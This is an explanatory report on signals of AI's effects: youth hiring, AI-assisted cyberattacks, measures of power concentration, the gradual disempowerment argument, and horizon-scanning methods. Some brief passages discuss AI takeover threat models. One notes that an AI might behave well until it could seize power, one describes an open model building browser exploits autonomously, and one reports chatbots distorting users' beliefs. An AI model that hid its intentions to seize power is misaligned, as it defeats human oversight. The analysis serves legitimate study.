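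A lasting fall in entry-level hiring for office work looks well supported, and AI is probably part of the reason, but the evidence doesn't support attributing a specific share of the fall to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they can't yet answer the question of cause definitively. They now publish the main series every month, so anyone can track the employment gap without waiting for the next paper.

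### France, Canada and Denmark

If AI caused the American gap, similar gaps should appear in other countries that use it, including some with different interest rates and hiring rules. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar declines, beginning in 2022, in the hiring of young people whose work is exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

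The French evidence resembles the American payroll data. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, the Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

By contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Job prospects for young Canadians also worsened in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market is weak for newcomers in general. AI could still be adding to a general slump, but only a difference between exposed and unexposed jobs would be evidence of that.

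*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found minimal effects on the earnings and hours of entry-level workers, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Part of the conflict with the American findings may come from what each study measures. The American gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, and pay has hardly changed there either. The Danish study also looks at who actually adopted AI, while exposure scores measure only what AI could do in a job. Comparisons based on adoption can mislead because employers choose whether to adopt, and a firm that is already growing may be keener to try new tools and may keep hiring for unrelated reasons.

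### Did AI make cyberattacks more common in autumn 2026?

Two signals about the same worry can also conflict. Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reported no detectable increase in the share affected, despite the launch of Claude Fable 5 between the two surveys. But on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

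The poll and the British statement could easily both be true. The poll covers American adults up to September, and the British statement covers organisations from September onwards. Customers may never learn of an attack on a company's servers. "No detectable increase" also doesn't rule out a real increase. If one adult in ten reported an incident and each poll had 2,000 respondents, the share would have to rise by about two percentage points, or a fifth, to exceed sampling error.

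The British report also has limits. According to Martin, the NCSC said that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, but it published no count to show the rise. It also said that the AI tools in use are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Such attacks make up a larger share of the reports, which could make AI's part in the total look bigger than it is. Three weeks earlier, officials had warned of a coming surge but acknowledged that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If the rise really began in September, the agency took about two months to announce it, even though it receives incident reports directly.

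Discoveries of flaws had increased first, much as AI use changes before hiring does. But Epoch AI (2026) cautions that the jump in recorded vulnerabilities may partly reflect more people looking for them, and that later corrections change the counts for past months. One revision raised the highest monthly count before Claude Mythos Preview from about 440 serious flaws to about 490. Because the count can change by a tenth after publication, it is a poor trigger for an alarm on its own. The two reports would be easier to reconcile if the NCSC published monthly incident numbers and Epoch AI repeated its June questions unchanged in a poll covering October and November.

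## How can a gradual concentration of power be measured?

Concentrated power in AI can mean four different things. A few companies may make most of the sales, or a few may own most of the chips. AI companies may keep their best models for themselves. Or people in general may lose influence over the economy and the state as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence. One of these can increase while another decreases. For example, a price war can spread cheap models around the world while fewer companies come to own the chips that run them.

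| Meaning | Possible indicator | Regular data? |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | Each developer's share of AI revenue | Patchy: company accounts and outside estimates |
| Ownership of compute | Each owner's share of the world's AI chips | Yes: quarterly estimates, some months late |
| Gap between internal and public models | Months from a company's first use of a model to its public release | No |
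| Loss of human influence | Share of important decisions that people still make | No, only one-off studies |

### One index and many markets

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the 30% firm buys the 10% firm, the shares become 40%, 40% and 20%, and the index rises to 3,600. A merger always adds twice the product of the two shares, here 2 × 30 × 10 = 600. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that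 adds more than 100 points to such a market is presumed to harm competition.

Before calculating the index, an observer has to decide which companies belong to the market. Ho and Wu's estimates of annualised revenue, which Stewart summarised in October 2026, also cover six Chinese developers. ByteDance had $4 billion, against $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, while Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had between $0.8 billion and $2.4 billion each. Concentration can also be measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of it five leading developers used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity). OpenAI used 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million.

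| Market | Measured by | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Revenue | 5,280 |
| Those two and the six Chinese developers | Revenue | 4,350 |
| The same eight and Google, at an invented $30 billion | Revenue | 3,170 |
| The six Chinese developers | Revenue | 2,280 |
| Five leading developers | Computing power used | 2,220 |
| All users of AI chips | Computing power used | At least 210 |

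Adding Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business, lowers the index by almost 1,200 points, about twice the effect of the merger in the example. The index in the last row is so low because the five developers used only about 31% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. That row's calculation treats all other chip users as tiny, which is wrong because Google and Meta also run large advertising systems on AI chips.

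Competition authorities usually define a market by asking whether buyers would switch elsewhere if a sole seller raised its price by about 5%. That test works badly for AI because the price of a fixed level of performance has recently fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 5% a week.

The index can also mislead when a challenger overtakes a leader. The growth rates Todd reported imply that Anthropic's share of the two American companies' combined revenue rose from about 18% at the start of 2025 to 39% at the end. The latest estimates put it at 62%. The HHI for the pair therefore fell from about 7,050 to 5,240 during 2025 and is now 5,280, having passed through its minimum of 5,000 when the two companies had equal revenue. An observer who watched only the index would have reported falling concentration during 2025 and hardly any change since, and would have missed that Anthropic had taken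 the lead.

The index also doesn't measure how rivals depend on one another. Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google, and SpaceX has begun renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A chart of revenue shares shows all of them as separate competitors.

### Who owns the chips

Chip ownership has the best regular data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines chip makers' sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates to assign the world's AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI calculated from these data that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its newsletter put the same companies' share at about two thirds, up from about 60%. The later shares differ by about four percentage points, but both versions show a rise of seven or eight points.

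A group chosen for being large at the end of a period will tend to have grown during it. The bias is probably small here, because most of these companies were already the obvious giants in 2024. Ownership also looks less concentrated than revenue by the HHI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25%. If the other four divided their 46% equally, the five would contribute about 1,150 points. An unequal split would add less than 300 points, because Google has the largest share and each of the others has more than 5%.

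Owning chips also differs from using them. Epoch AI counts a rented chip as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear among the owners. A cloud company can decline to renew a contract, but a developer with a long lease decides what runs on the chips in the meantime. The ownership figures for the end of 2025 came out only in April 2026, and the estimates of use only in September.

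Meanwhile, total computing power keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months (12 × log 2 / log 2.5 ≈ 9.1), compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests that it may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them by the end of July. Until those sales appear in its accounts, observers can't tell whether any slowdown is temporary or lasting.

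A slowdown in chip production would affect concentration as well as the pace of progress. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of 2024 and 2025. If the five leading developers together grew that fast while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would rise from 31% to 49% in one year and 78% in two. They could not keep this up for long. Epoch AI expects that the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. If chip production slowed, they would reach that point sooner.

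Chip shipments show changes in computing power earlier than ownership estimates do, but they are easy to misread because they don't show who received the chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's custom chips, doubled its shipments of computing power in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Google owned about 5 million at the end of 2025, so its share would jump if it received the whole delivery, but Anthropic had planned to buy a large number of the same chips in 2026.

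Countries raise the same problem of definition. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. The second figure includes chips that China makes itself. Other estimates for China run from 5% to 15%:

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones (end of 2025) | Just over 5% |
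| Chips that ended up in China since 2022, from customs records | About 10% |
| Computing power that China can reach, with rented cloud capacity and smuggled chips | About 12.5% |
| Known clusters of AI chips located in China (May 2025) | 15% |

The third figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the last from Epoch AI. An American official who wants to know whether export controls work would reasonably use a different row from a Chinese company looking for chips to rent. The apparent drop from 15% in May 2025 to 5% at the end of that year is mostly due to a change of definition.

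Trade records also give some idea of what the lowest figure misses. In the fifteen months to June 2025, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of goods to China. Stewart notes that the gap does not prove smuggling but fits known cases of it.

### Signals that point the other way

Falling prices and open-weight models spread AI more widely. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, scored 160 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests. The closed models with the closest scores were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 157 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5, at 162 in April (comparison summarised by Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By this comparison, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models in October, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

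A lag measured in months can hide a growing gap in capability. The best closed models had reached 171 by then, 11 points ahead of the open ones. If closed models improved faster and open models stayed six or seven months behind, the gap in points would widen. Both the lag and the gap are worth recording.

Some tasks need only the AI capability that was available last spring. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox browser by studying published security fixes that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human help, though the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Anyone can download the model, so control over this ability has already spread.

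Economic power may depend more on how many copies of a model someone can run. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on a cheap open-weight model. Releasing a model for free does little to change who owns the chips. If AI workers became useful enough, a company with a quarter of the world's chips could employ about a quarter of those workers.

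The gap between internal and public models is the hardest of the company measures to track. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public on 13 October. The gap was at least thirteen days, because Google's own staff had the model earlier. Outsiders can calculate the gap only after a model's release, so the average omits models that are never released, which may have the largest gaps. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the figures private, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed. The open-weight lag above is measured only against the best public models, and the lag behind the best internal models must be at least as long.

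### The DeepSeek shock

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping almost $600 billion off its market value, a record one-day loss for an American company. Over the weekend a chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American app store. Investors feared that good AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, although the evidence for this had been public for weeks.

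| Date | Public signal |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V2 model so cheaply that it sets off a price war in China |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek previews a reasoning model, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview, and reports similar results in mathematics |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 with open weights and puts the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model, at about 1/27 of o1's price per word of output |
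| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia falls 17% |

The American stock market was open for four days between R1's release and the crash, and Nvidia's stock ended that week higher than the week before.

One reason investors missed the signals may be that a signal's strength depends on who receives it. Under Van Veen and Ortt's definition, a signal is weak when it is far from the perceiver's frame of reference. For most fund managers, that would describe a technical report on a Chinese model, published between Christmas and New Year. An app at the top of the download chart needed no interpretation, and traders could also see from its ranking that all the others had seen the news.

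The direction of the signal was also unclear, because cheaper models might reduce the demand for chips or raise it by making more uses affordable. The best-known number, DeepSeek's $5.6 million, was easy to misread. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and its report said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Many people compared it with the entire budgets of American companies.

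A table like this one, made after the event, makes its signals look more reliable than they were, as Arnold suspected of Ansoff's historical cases. Alibaba previewed an open-weight reasoning model in late November 2024, and Moonshot announced a reasoning model on the same day as R1, though without releasing its weights. Neither announcement moved Nvidia's share price much. Someone who sold at each such release would have acted on several false alarms before the correct one. In December, an observer could have justified the narrower conclusion that open-weight models were only months behind in reasoning.

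That conclusion has held up. The fear about chips looks like a false alarm, since Nvidia recovered more than 40% of its loss the next day and the world has kept adding computing power 2.5 times as fast each year as the year before. DeepSeek also did not redistribute the revenue. Its annualised revenue of $1 billion is less than 1% of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn together.

### Losing influence without a takeover

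Chips and revenue measure how power is divided among companies and countries. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about people as a whole, and argue that they could lose influence without any AI seizing power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and striking, and the systems can't run without human work.
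2. AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes the second reason and weakens the first. A strike has little force when AI can replace the strikers, and an automated police force contains nobody who might refuse an order.
3. Each system affects the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping laws and opinion, which makes further replacement easier.
4. Human influence could therefore shrink, through many sensible local decisions, until people can no longer direct resources towards what they need.

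Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. People could meanwhile be getting richer, with strong growth and improving public services, so the usual economic statistics might show no sign of the change.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive risk, a sudden event that ends or cripples humanity, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's imagined 2040, fake content has ruined public debate, networks of hacked devices attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of these would be fatal alone. Kasirzadeh's gradual scenario ends in a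 breakdown that everybody would notice, while the systems in Kulveit and colleagues' gradual account may run smoothly.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out resistance. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised opposition, from English machine-breakers in 1811 to the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues did consider opposition, but they think that surveillance and automated policing could stop it early. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people organise before or after states acquire those tools.

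Another objection, common among AI safety researchers, is that somebody will still own the AI. If AI does what its owners want, shareholders will get the profits, ministers and executives will make the decisions, and power will be extremely concentrated among humans rather than lost by all of them. This seems the likelier outcome, at least as long as the owners understand what their systems do. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning that capital may not be enough to keep power, because England's landed aristocrats were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, so the example is better evidence that one elite can replace another than that everyone can be disempowered.

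Each of these positions should be able to lose:

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Influence erodes as human work loses value | Labour's share of income falls far in several countries, and their governments remain as responsive to voters as before |
| Small harms accumulate until a trigger brings collapse | AI-related shocks become more frequent, and institutions recover from them as fast as ever |
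| Catastrophe comes as a sudden event | Very capable AI works for many years with wide freedom and makes no serious attempt to take control |
| Resistance will interrupt the slide | Strikes, protests and new laws multiply, and AI spreads at the same pace in the same uses |
| Human owners will keep control | Shareholders and ministers try to change what AI-run organisations do, and fail |

Some of this evidence would arrive too late to help. The last observation would mean that control was already lost. The observation against sudden catastrophe is weak because an AI that meant to seize power might behave well until it could succeed.

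The claim that people will lose influence as AI replaces their labour is easier to test early, because oil states are a rough precedent. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from, though oil never replaced Norway's voters as workers, teachers or soldiers. The first statistic to watch would be labour's share of American income, which has been about 60% for more than a century by Kulveit and colleagues' figures. While that share holds steady, the replacement of human labour has hardly started.

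Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct indicators, such as AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Nobody collects most of these regularly, and some are ambiguous. Laws were already growing longer before AI, and a company may record a person's signature on a decision its software made.

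The closest thing to a measurement of gradual power concentration is a study of individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over value judgements and personal decisions. In some cases, people asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

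Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The rise followed the release of new Claude models, but a different set of people may also have started leaving ratings. Users rated these conversations higher than average, so a company that trains its models on user approval could make the problem worse without noticing. To turn the study into an indicator, Anthropic would have to score a random sample of conversations every month by the same method. Even then, the indicator would only track how people use a chatbot, so it would miss the loss of influence over an automated government among citizens who never ask a chatbot for advice.

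## Do methods of scanning for weak signals work?

Horizon scanning is an organised, repeated search of many sources for developments that few people are watching yet, whereas time horizons, payroll records and chip counts measure things that somebody already thought worth measuring. Health services, conservationists and companies have run horizon scans for years but have seldom checked which of the developments they flagged turned out to matter. The few checks that exist suggest that scanning beats chance but produces many false alarms. Organisations also lose some signals after collecting them.

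### How a scan runs

One of the longest-running examples is an annual scan for nature conservation. It began in 2009, after American and European policies to promote biofuels had caught conservationists unprepared, as Sutherland and Ockendon recount in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019). A scan of this kind has roughly six steps:

1. Panel members collect items from their reading and their contacts.
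2. The organisers filter out duplicates, items outside the subject, and issues that the field already knows well.
3. They cluster items about the same development, so that ten reports on one product count once.
4. Experts score each item, usually for novelty and likely impact.
5. The panel discusses the highest-ranked items and scores them again.
6. Years later, somebody reviews which items mattered.

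Most scans stop after step 5. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 26 that scored 96 issues, discussed the top 35 and chose 15. The 15 included low-power AI chips for monitoring wildlife and changes in land use caused by appetite-suppressing drugs.

Such a scan is cheap. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000. They found that specific items, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, worked better than vague ones. They also struggled to recruit people who understood a wide range of new technologies, and that difficulty would be a serious handicap in a scan of AI development.

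### Counting rare words that spread

A panel can read only a small part of what people publish, so some researchers count words instead. In 2012 Yoon proposed looking for terms that are still rare but growing fast. Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022), in *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning*, give the formula for a term's visibility in year j:

visibility = (mentions of the term / papers that year) × (1 − w × (n − j))

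Here n is the number of years and w is a small weight that favours recent years. Ebadi and colleagues used w = 0.05, so with three years of data, the years count for 0.90, 0.95 and 1, from oldest to newest. A second measure, diffusion, replaces mentions with the number of papers that contain the term.

The analyst plots each term's average frequency against its growth, once for visibility (the "emergence map") and once for diffusion (the "issue map"). The medians divide each map into four parts. On each map, a term is weak if it is rare and fast-growing, strong if common and fast-growing, "latent" if rare and slow-growing, and "well known" if common and slow-growing. Only terms that are weak on both maps count as weak signals. The table shows the method applied to an invented collection of 1,000 AI papers a year.

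| Term | Mentions in years 1, 2, 3 | Papers in years 1, 2, 3 | Emergence map | Issue map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 200, 400, 800 | 100, 190, 361 | Strong | Strong |
| Agent sandbox | 4, 10, 25 | 2, 5, 8 | Weak | Weak |
| One laboratory's product | 5, 20, 45 | 4, 4, 4 | Weak | Latent |
| Expert system | 25, 24, 25 | 16, 15, 16 | Latent | Latent |
| Neural network | 800, 820, 840 | 400, 405, 410 | Well known | Well known |
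| Benchmark | 300, 315, 330 | 200, 205, 210 | Well known | Strong |

Only "agent sandbox" passes. The product fails because the same few papers mention it more and more often, but it doesn't spread to others. *WISDOM* (2024), which proposes a newer method, lists this rule among the main limitations of Yoon's approach. The rule is probably right in this example, but it would also discard a technique that one laboratory developed intensively before anyone copied it.

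On the issue map, "benchmark" is a strong signal, although the number of papers containing it grew by only about 2.5% a year. A term is classed as fast-growing if its growth rate is above the median, so half of the terms qualify even when little is changing.

Small counts can also produce false signals. Suppose a term appears in an average of four papers a year, with no trend. About 1.2% of the time, it will appear by chance in two or fewer papers in the first year and eight or more in the third. Among 2,000 such terms, about 24 would look at least as promising as "agent sandbox". Ebadi and colleagues found 442 signals among 4,366 terms from 21,590 publications on hypersonic flight, and specialists checked the signals. That check gives some protection against flukes, but it doesn't show whether the maps would have picked out important terms early or how many they missed.

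Newer tools track topics instead of single words. *BERTrend* (2024) uses a neural network to group documents by meaning and follows the groups over time, which helps when writers use different words for the same idea. But according to *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), researchers still usually evaluate such methods through case studies or indirect measures of trends, because they lack verified lists of early signals.

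### Language models as scanners

Zhou and colleagues built a list of weak signals in AI research. Within 25 established topics, such as large language models, they searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for problems and methods that had started out rare and then grown. They kept a candidate only if its share of the topic's papers in 2024 was at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. Two researchers then reviewed the 125 candidates that passed the numerical tests and accepted 66.

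Seven AI systems were then given each topic and asked for at least ten early signals, using only evidence up to the end of 2023. The best system, DeepSeek-R1, found 18.5% of the listed signals in its top ten guesses. Its F1 score, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of signals found, was 10.1%. The scored lists held only 2.2 signals on average, so even ten guesses that included all of them would have scored about 36%.

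The test was easier than real scanning in one respect, because the systems knew which topics had become important. Some of the models had also learned from texts written after 2023 and may have remembered the outcome. But the matching was strict. Two people judged a sample of 100 unmatched guesses without seeing the list, and one found 57% of them defensible as weak signals while the other found 49%. So the systems may be better than their scores. It may also be far easier for a language model to produce plausible weak signals than for anyone to tell which of them are real.

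Giving a system more to read helped only up to a point. One research agent found 6.6% of the signals without searching, 18.2% with eight rounds of searches, and 10.4% with no limit on searches. Zhou and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But newer models did not reliably do better in their results. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-5.4, which was released about ten months later.

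Other researchers use AI to sort the material people would otherwise have to read. In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called AIDOC at Newcastle University's Innovation Observatory, which scans for new medicines and medical technology. A person marks at least three relevant items, and the tool puts the most similar items first. In principle, reviewers could find 95% of the relevant items while reading about 65% less, but they can't tell when they have reached 95% because they don't know how many relevant items remain. With a rule for deciding when to stop, the reduction in reading fell to about 20%.

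These figures measure agreement with human screeners, who may have rejected the item that later mattered. Sorting by similarity also favours items like those already accepted, so the most unusual ones rank lowest. The Observatory's news-search tool has the same tendency, because it ranks an article higher if it appears early in Google's results and if several searches return it. Both tools are better suited to scanning for drugs in a known disease area than to finding something nobody expects.

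A chatbot can err in the opposite direction, by accepting too much. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) describes asking the chatbot Copilot whether an outbreak of conjunctivitis in cattle was a weak signal for human health. Copilot treated the outbreak as a signal without directly answering the question. This is only one exchange, but a chatbot that accepts everything it is shown would be no use for filtering signals.

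### Scans scored against what happened

The organisers of the conservation scan reviewed their 2009 list after ten years. Sutherland and Ockendon report that almost all of its issues had grown in importance, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensing technology. Exceptions included changes in denitrifying bacteria.

This is encouraging, but the test was lenient. The organisers evaluated their own scan, and many environmental problems grew over that decade whether or not a panel had picked them. A fairer test would also track the rejected issues. The 2026 panel rejected 81 of its 96 issues. If those grow in importance about as often as the 15 it chose, the panel's scoring will have added little.

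Misses are harder to count because nobody records what a panel failed to think of. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a South African panel's 2020 scan identified the risk of diseases passing from animals to people. But *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* acknowledges that the panel had not considered how a pandemic would affect conservation. The 2026 panel proposed a review about every five years.

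Health services have produced the most rigorous scoring. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, treated Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre as if it were a medical test. They compared its predictions about new health technologies with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter, and had correctly passed over 73% of those that didn't. Yet only 14% of the flagged technologies mattered. The published percentages and their margins of error fit counts close to these:

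| | Had a large impact | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 7 | 111 | 118 |

By these counts, about 6% of all the technologies proved important. Those the centre flagged were more than twice as likely to be important, but six out of seven flags were still false alarms. Of the technologies it didn't flag, 98% proved unimportant, which is only slightly higher than the 94% for all the technologies.

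The 71% is very uncertain because it is based on only seven important technologies, and its confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%. Simpson and colleagues add that an early warning can reduce a technology's impact, because warning systems exist partly to help control how quickly hospitals adopt new technologies. A successful warning may then look like a false alarm. Any scan that leads to action has this problem, including one that persuades a government to regulate a risky use of AI.

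*Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) followed 693 medicines that the Innovation Observatory had sent to NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments. NICE took up 94% of them. By November 2021, 70 had published guidance, 137 had stopped before reaching it, and most of the rest were still in progress. Most of the 137 stopped because of manufacturers' decisions, such as withdrawing an application for approval. NICE sent another 27 medicines back, usually because they had arrived too early.

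The 94% figure suggests that the Observatory's reports were useful to NICE, but these results don't show whether the medicines mattered to patients or which medicines the Observatory overlooked. The task was also much easier than spotting weak signals in general, because a medicine has registered clinical trials and a named manufacturer, and drug companies enter their plans in a national database. Even so, a fifth of the medicines stalled for reasons the scanners could hardly have foreseen.

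There seems to be no comparable scoring of company scans or of scans of AI. Without such scoring, it is hard to tell whether a scan that flags more items catches more real signals or is just less selective.

### Three filters

Ansoff thought that organisations lose signals even when the evidence is available. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, describe three filters from Ansoff's later work. The imaginary company that answers customer calls for other businesses could fail at any of them:

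- **The surveillance filter** consists of the methods and sources a firm uses to gather information. If the company's analysts read only the telephone industry's press, they won't come across chatbots at all.
- **The mentality filter** is what managers already believe. They hear about chatbots and dismiss them because customers have always wanted to speak to a person.
- **The power filter** protects people's positions. The head of the call centres, whose department would shrink, delays the report or asks for more evidence.

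Text mining and language models let more signals through the first filter but do little about the other two. American investors could read about DeepSeek's cheap models for weeks before they sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025, so a better search would hardly have helped them.

Ilmola and Kuusi studied these filters at a global energy company in spring 2004. They randomly divided managers and senior experts into four groups and collected their observations anonymously online. Two groups answered an open question about challenges to the firm's strategy, and the other two answered a narrower one about new opportunities. Of the 170 people invited, 130 sent in 342 signals. Participants then rated a random selection for relevance. Together, the signals that everybody rated highly described the company's existing strategy. Ilmola and Kuusi therefore looked for weak signals among those with a low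 average rating and wide disagreement.

The way people worked on these signals clearly affected the results. People who wrote scenarios individually online covered 8.7 issues per description, and 40% of their ideas were radical. A group that met for two workshops covered four issues per description, chose four descriptions that were all about production, and deleted the parts that didn't fit. But its members argued their points in more detail. The open question produced more signals than the narrow one but not much more variety.

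The study covers one company, the groups had somewhat different tasks, and Ilmola and Kuusi dropped one group because its task had changed. They also never checked which signals proved right, so the radical ideas may mostly have been bad. Still, the result is a reason to worry about the standard procedure. The conservation panel ranks issues by the median score, a change its organisers made to reduce bias. If five experts score an item 2, 2, 3, 9 and 10, its median is 3 and it drops out, although two of the five thought it very important. Listing the items that divide the panel, as Ilmola and Kuusi did, would keep such an item from being lost and take little extra work.

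### Managers with weak signals in front of them

Successful managers seem to know about their own perceptual filters. Van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub (2019), in *Compensating for perceptual filters in weak signal assessments*, interviewed 13 top managers of leading Dutch companies about decisions that had begun with outside information. The managers said they put off judgement until they had discussed a signal with people who saw things differently, and some said they looked for information that contradicted their own views. However, the study did not include less successful firms, so it cannot show whether these habits contributed to the success. Managers may also remember their good decisions as more methodical than they were.

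Van Veen's experiment in *Straws That Tell the Wind* (2020) was less encouraging. It asked 20 top managers to interpret a set of signals and analysed 208 of their responses. The further a signal was from what the managers knew, the less they interpreted it, because they had little knowledge to connect it to. Earlier studies had suggested the opposite, that people would think longer about weaker signals because these are harder to understand. If this result is typical, forwarding a list of strange items to a board will achieve little unless somebody first works out what each item would mean for the organisation.

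*Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory* (Venugopal, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, found that machine learning did not seem to improve the detection of weak signals. The thesis drew on interviews and on observation of people using machine-learning output in foresight exercises. Experts saw little in the output that they didn't already know, though novices found it useful. Managers' filters persisted, and the machines seemed to amplify them.

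The difference between experts and novices follows almost from the definition of a weak signal, because an item an expert already knows isn't a weak signal to that expert. The thesis measured whether people found the output valuable, not whether the signals came true, so it is decent evidence about how people use these tools but can't settle whether a machine could find something experts had missed.

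### Scanning AI papers, patents and job advertisements

If a team scanned AI research as successfully as the British health centre did its own scanning, about four of every 30 items it flagged in a year would matter, and it would miss about two more. If each flagged item took a week of closer watching, the team would spend 30 weeks to find those four, which would be worthwhile for a government or a large company. The real results would probably be worse, because AI developers have no equivalent of the drug companies' database of plans.

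Papers are the best of the three sources because researchers often post them within weeks of doing the work. Ideas change names as they spread, so an analyst should follow citations as well as words, as Zhou and colleagues did for 2024. The analyst should also compare the number of rare terms that grow quickly each year with the number expected by chance. A scan of papers will still miss whatever companies keep to themselves, which includes much of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

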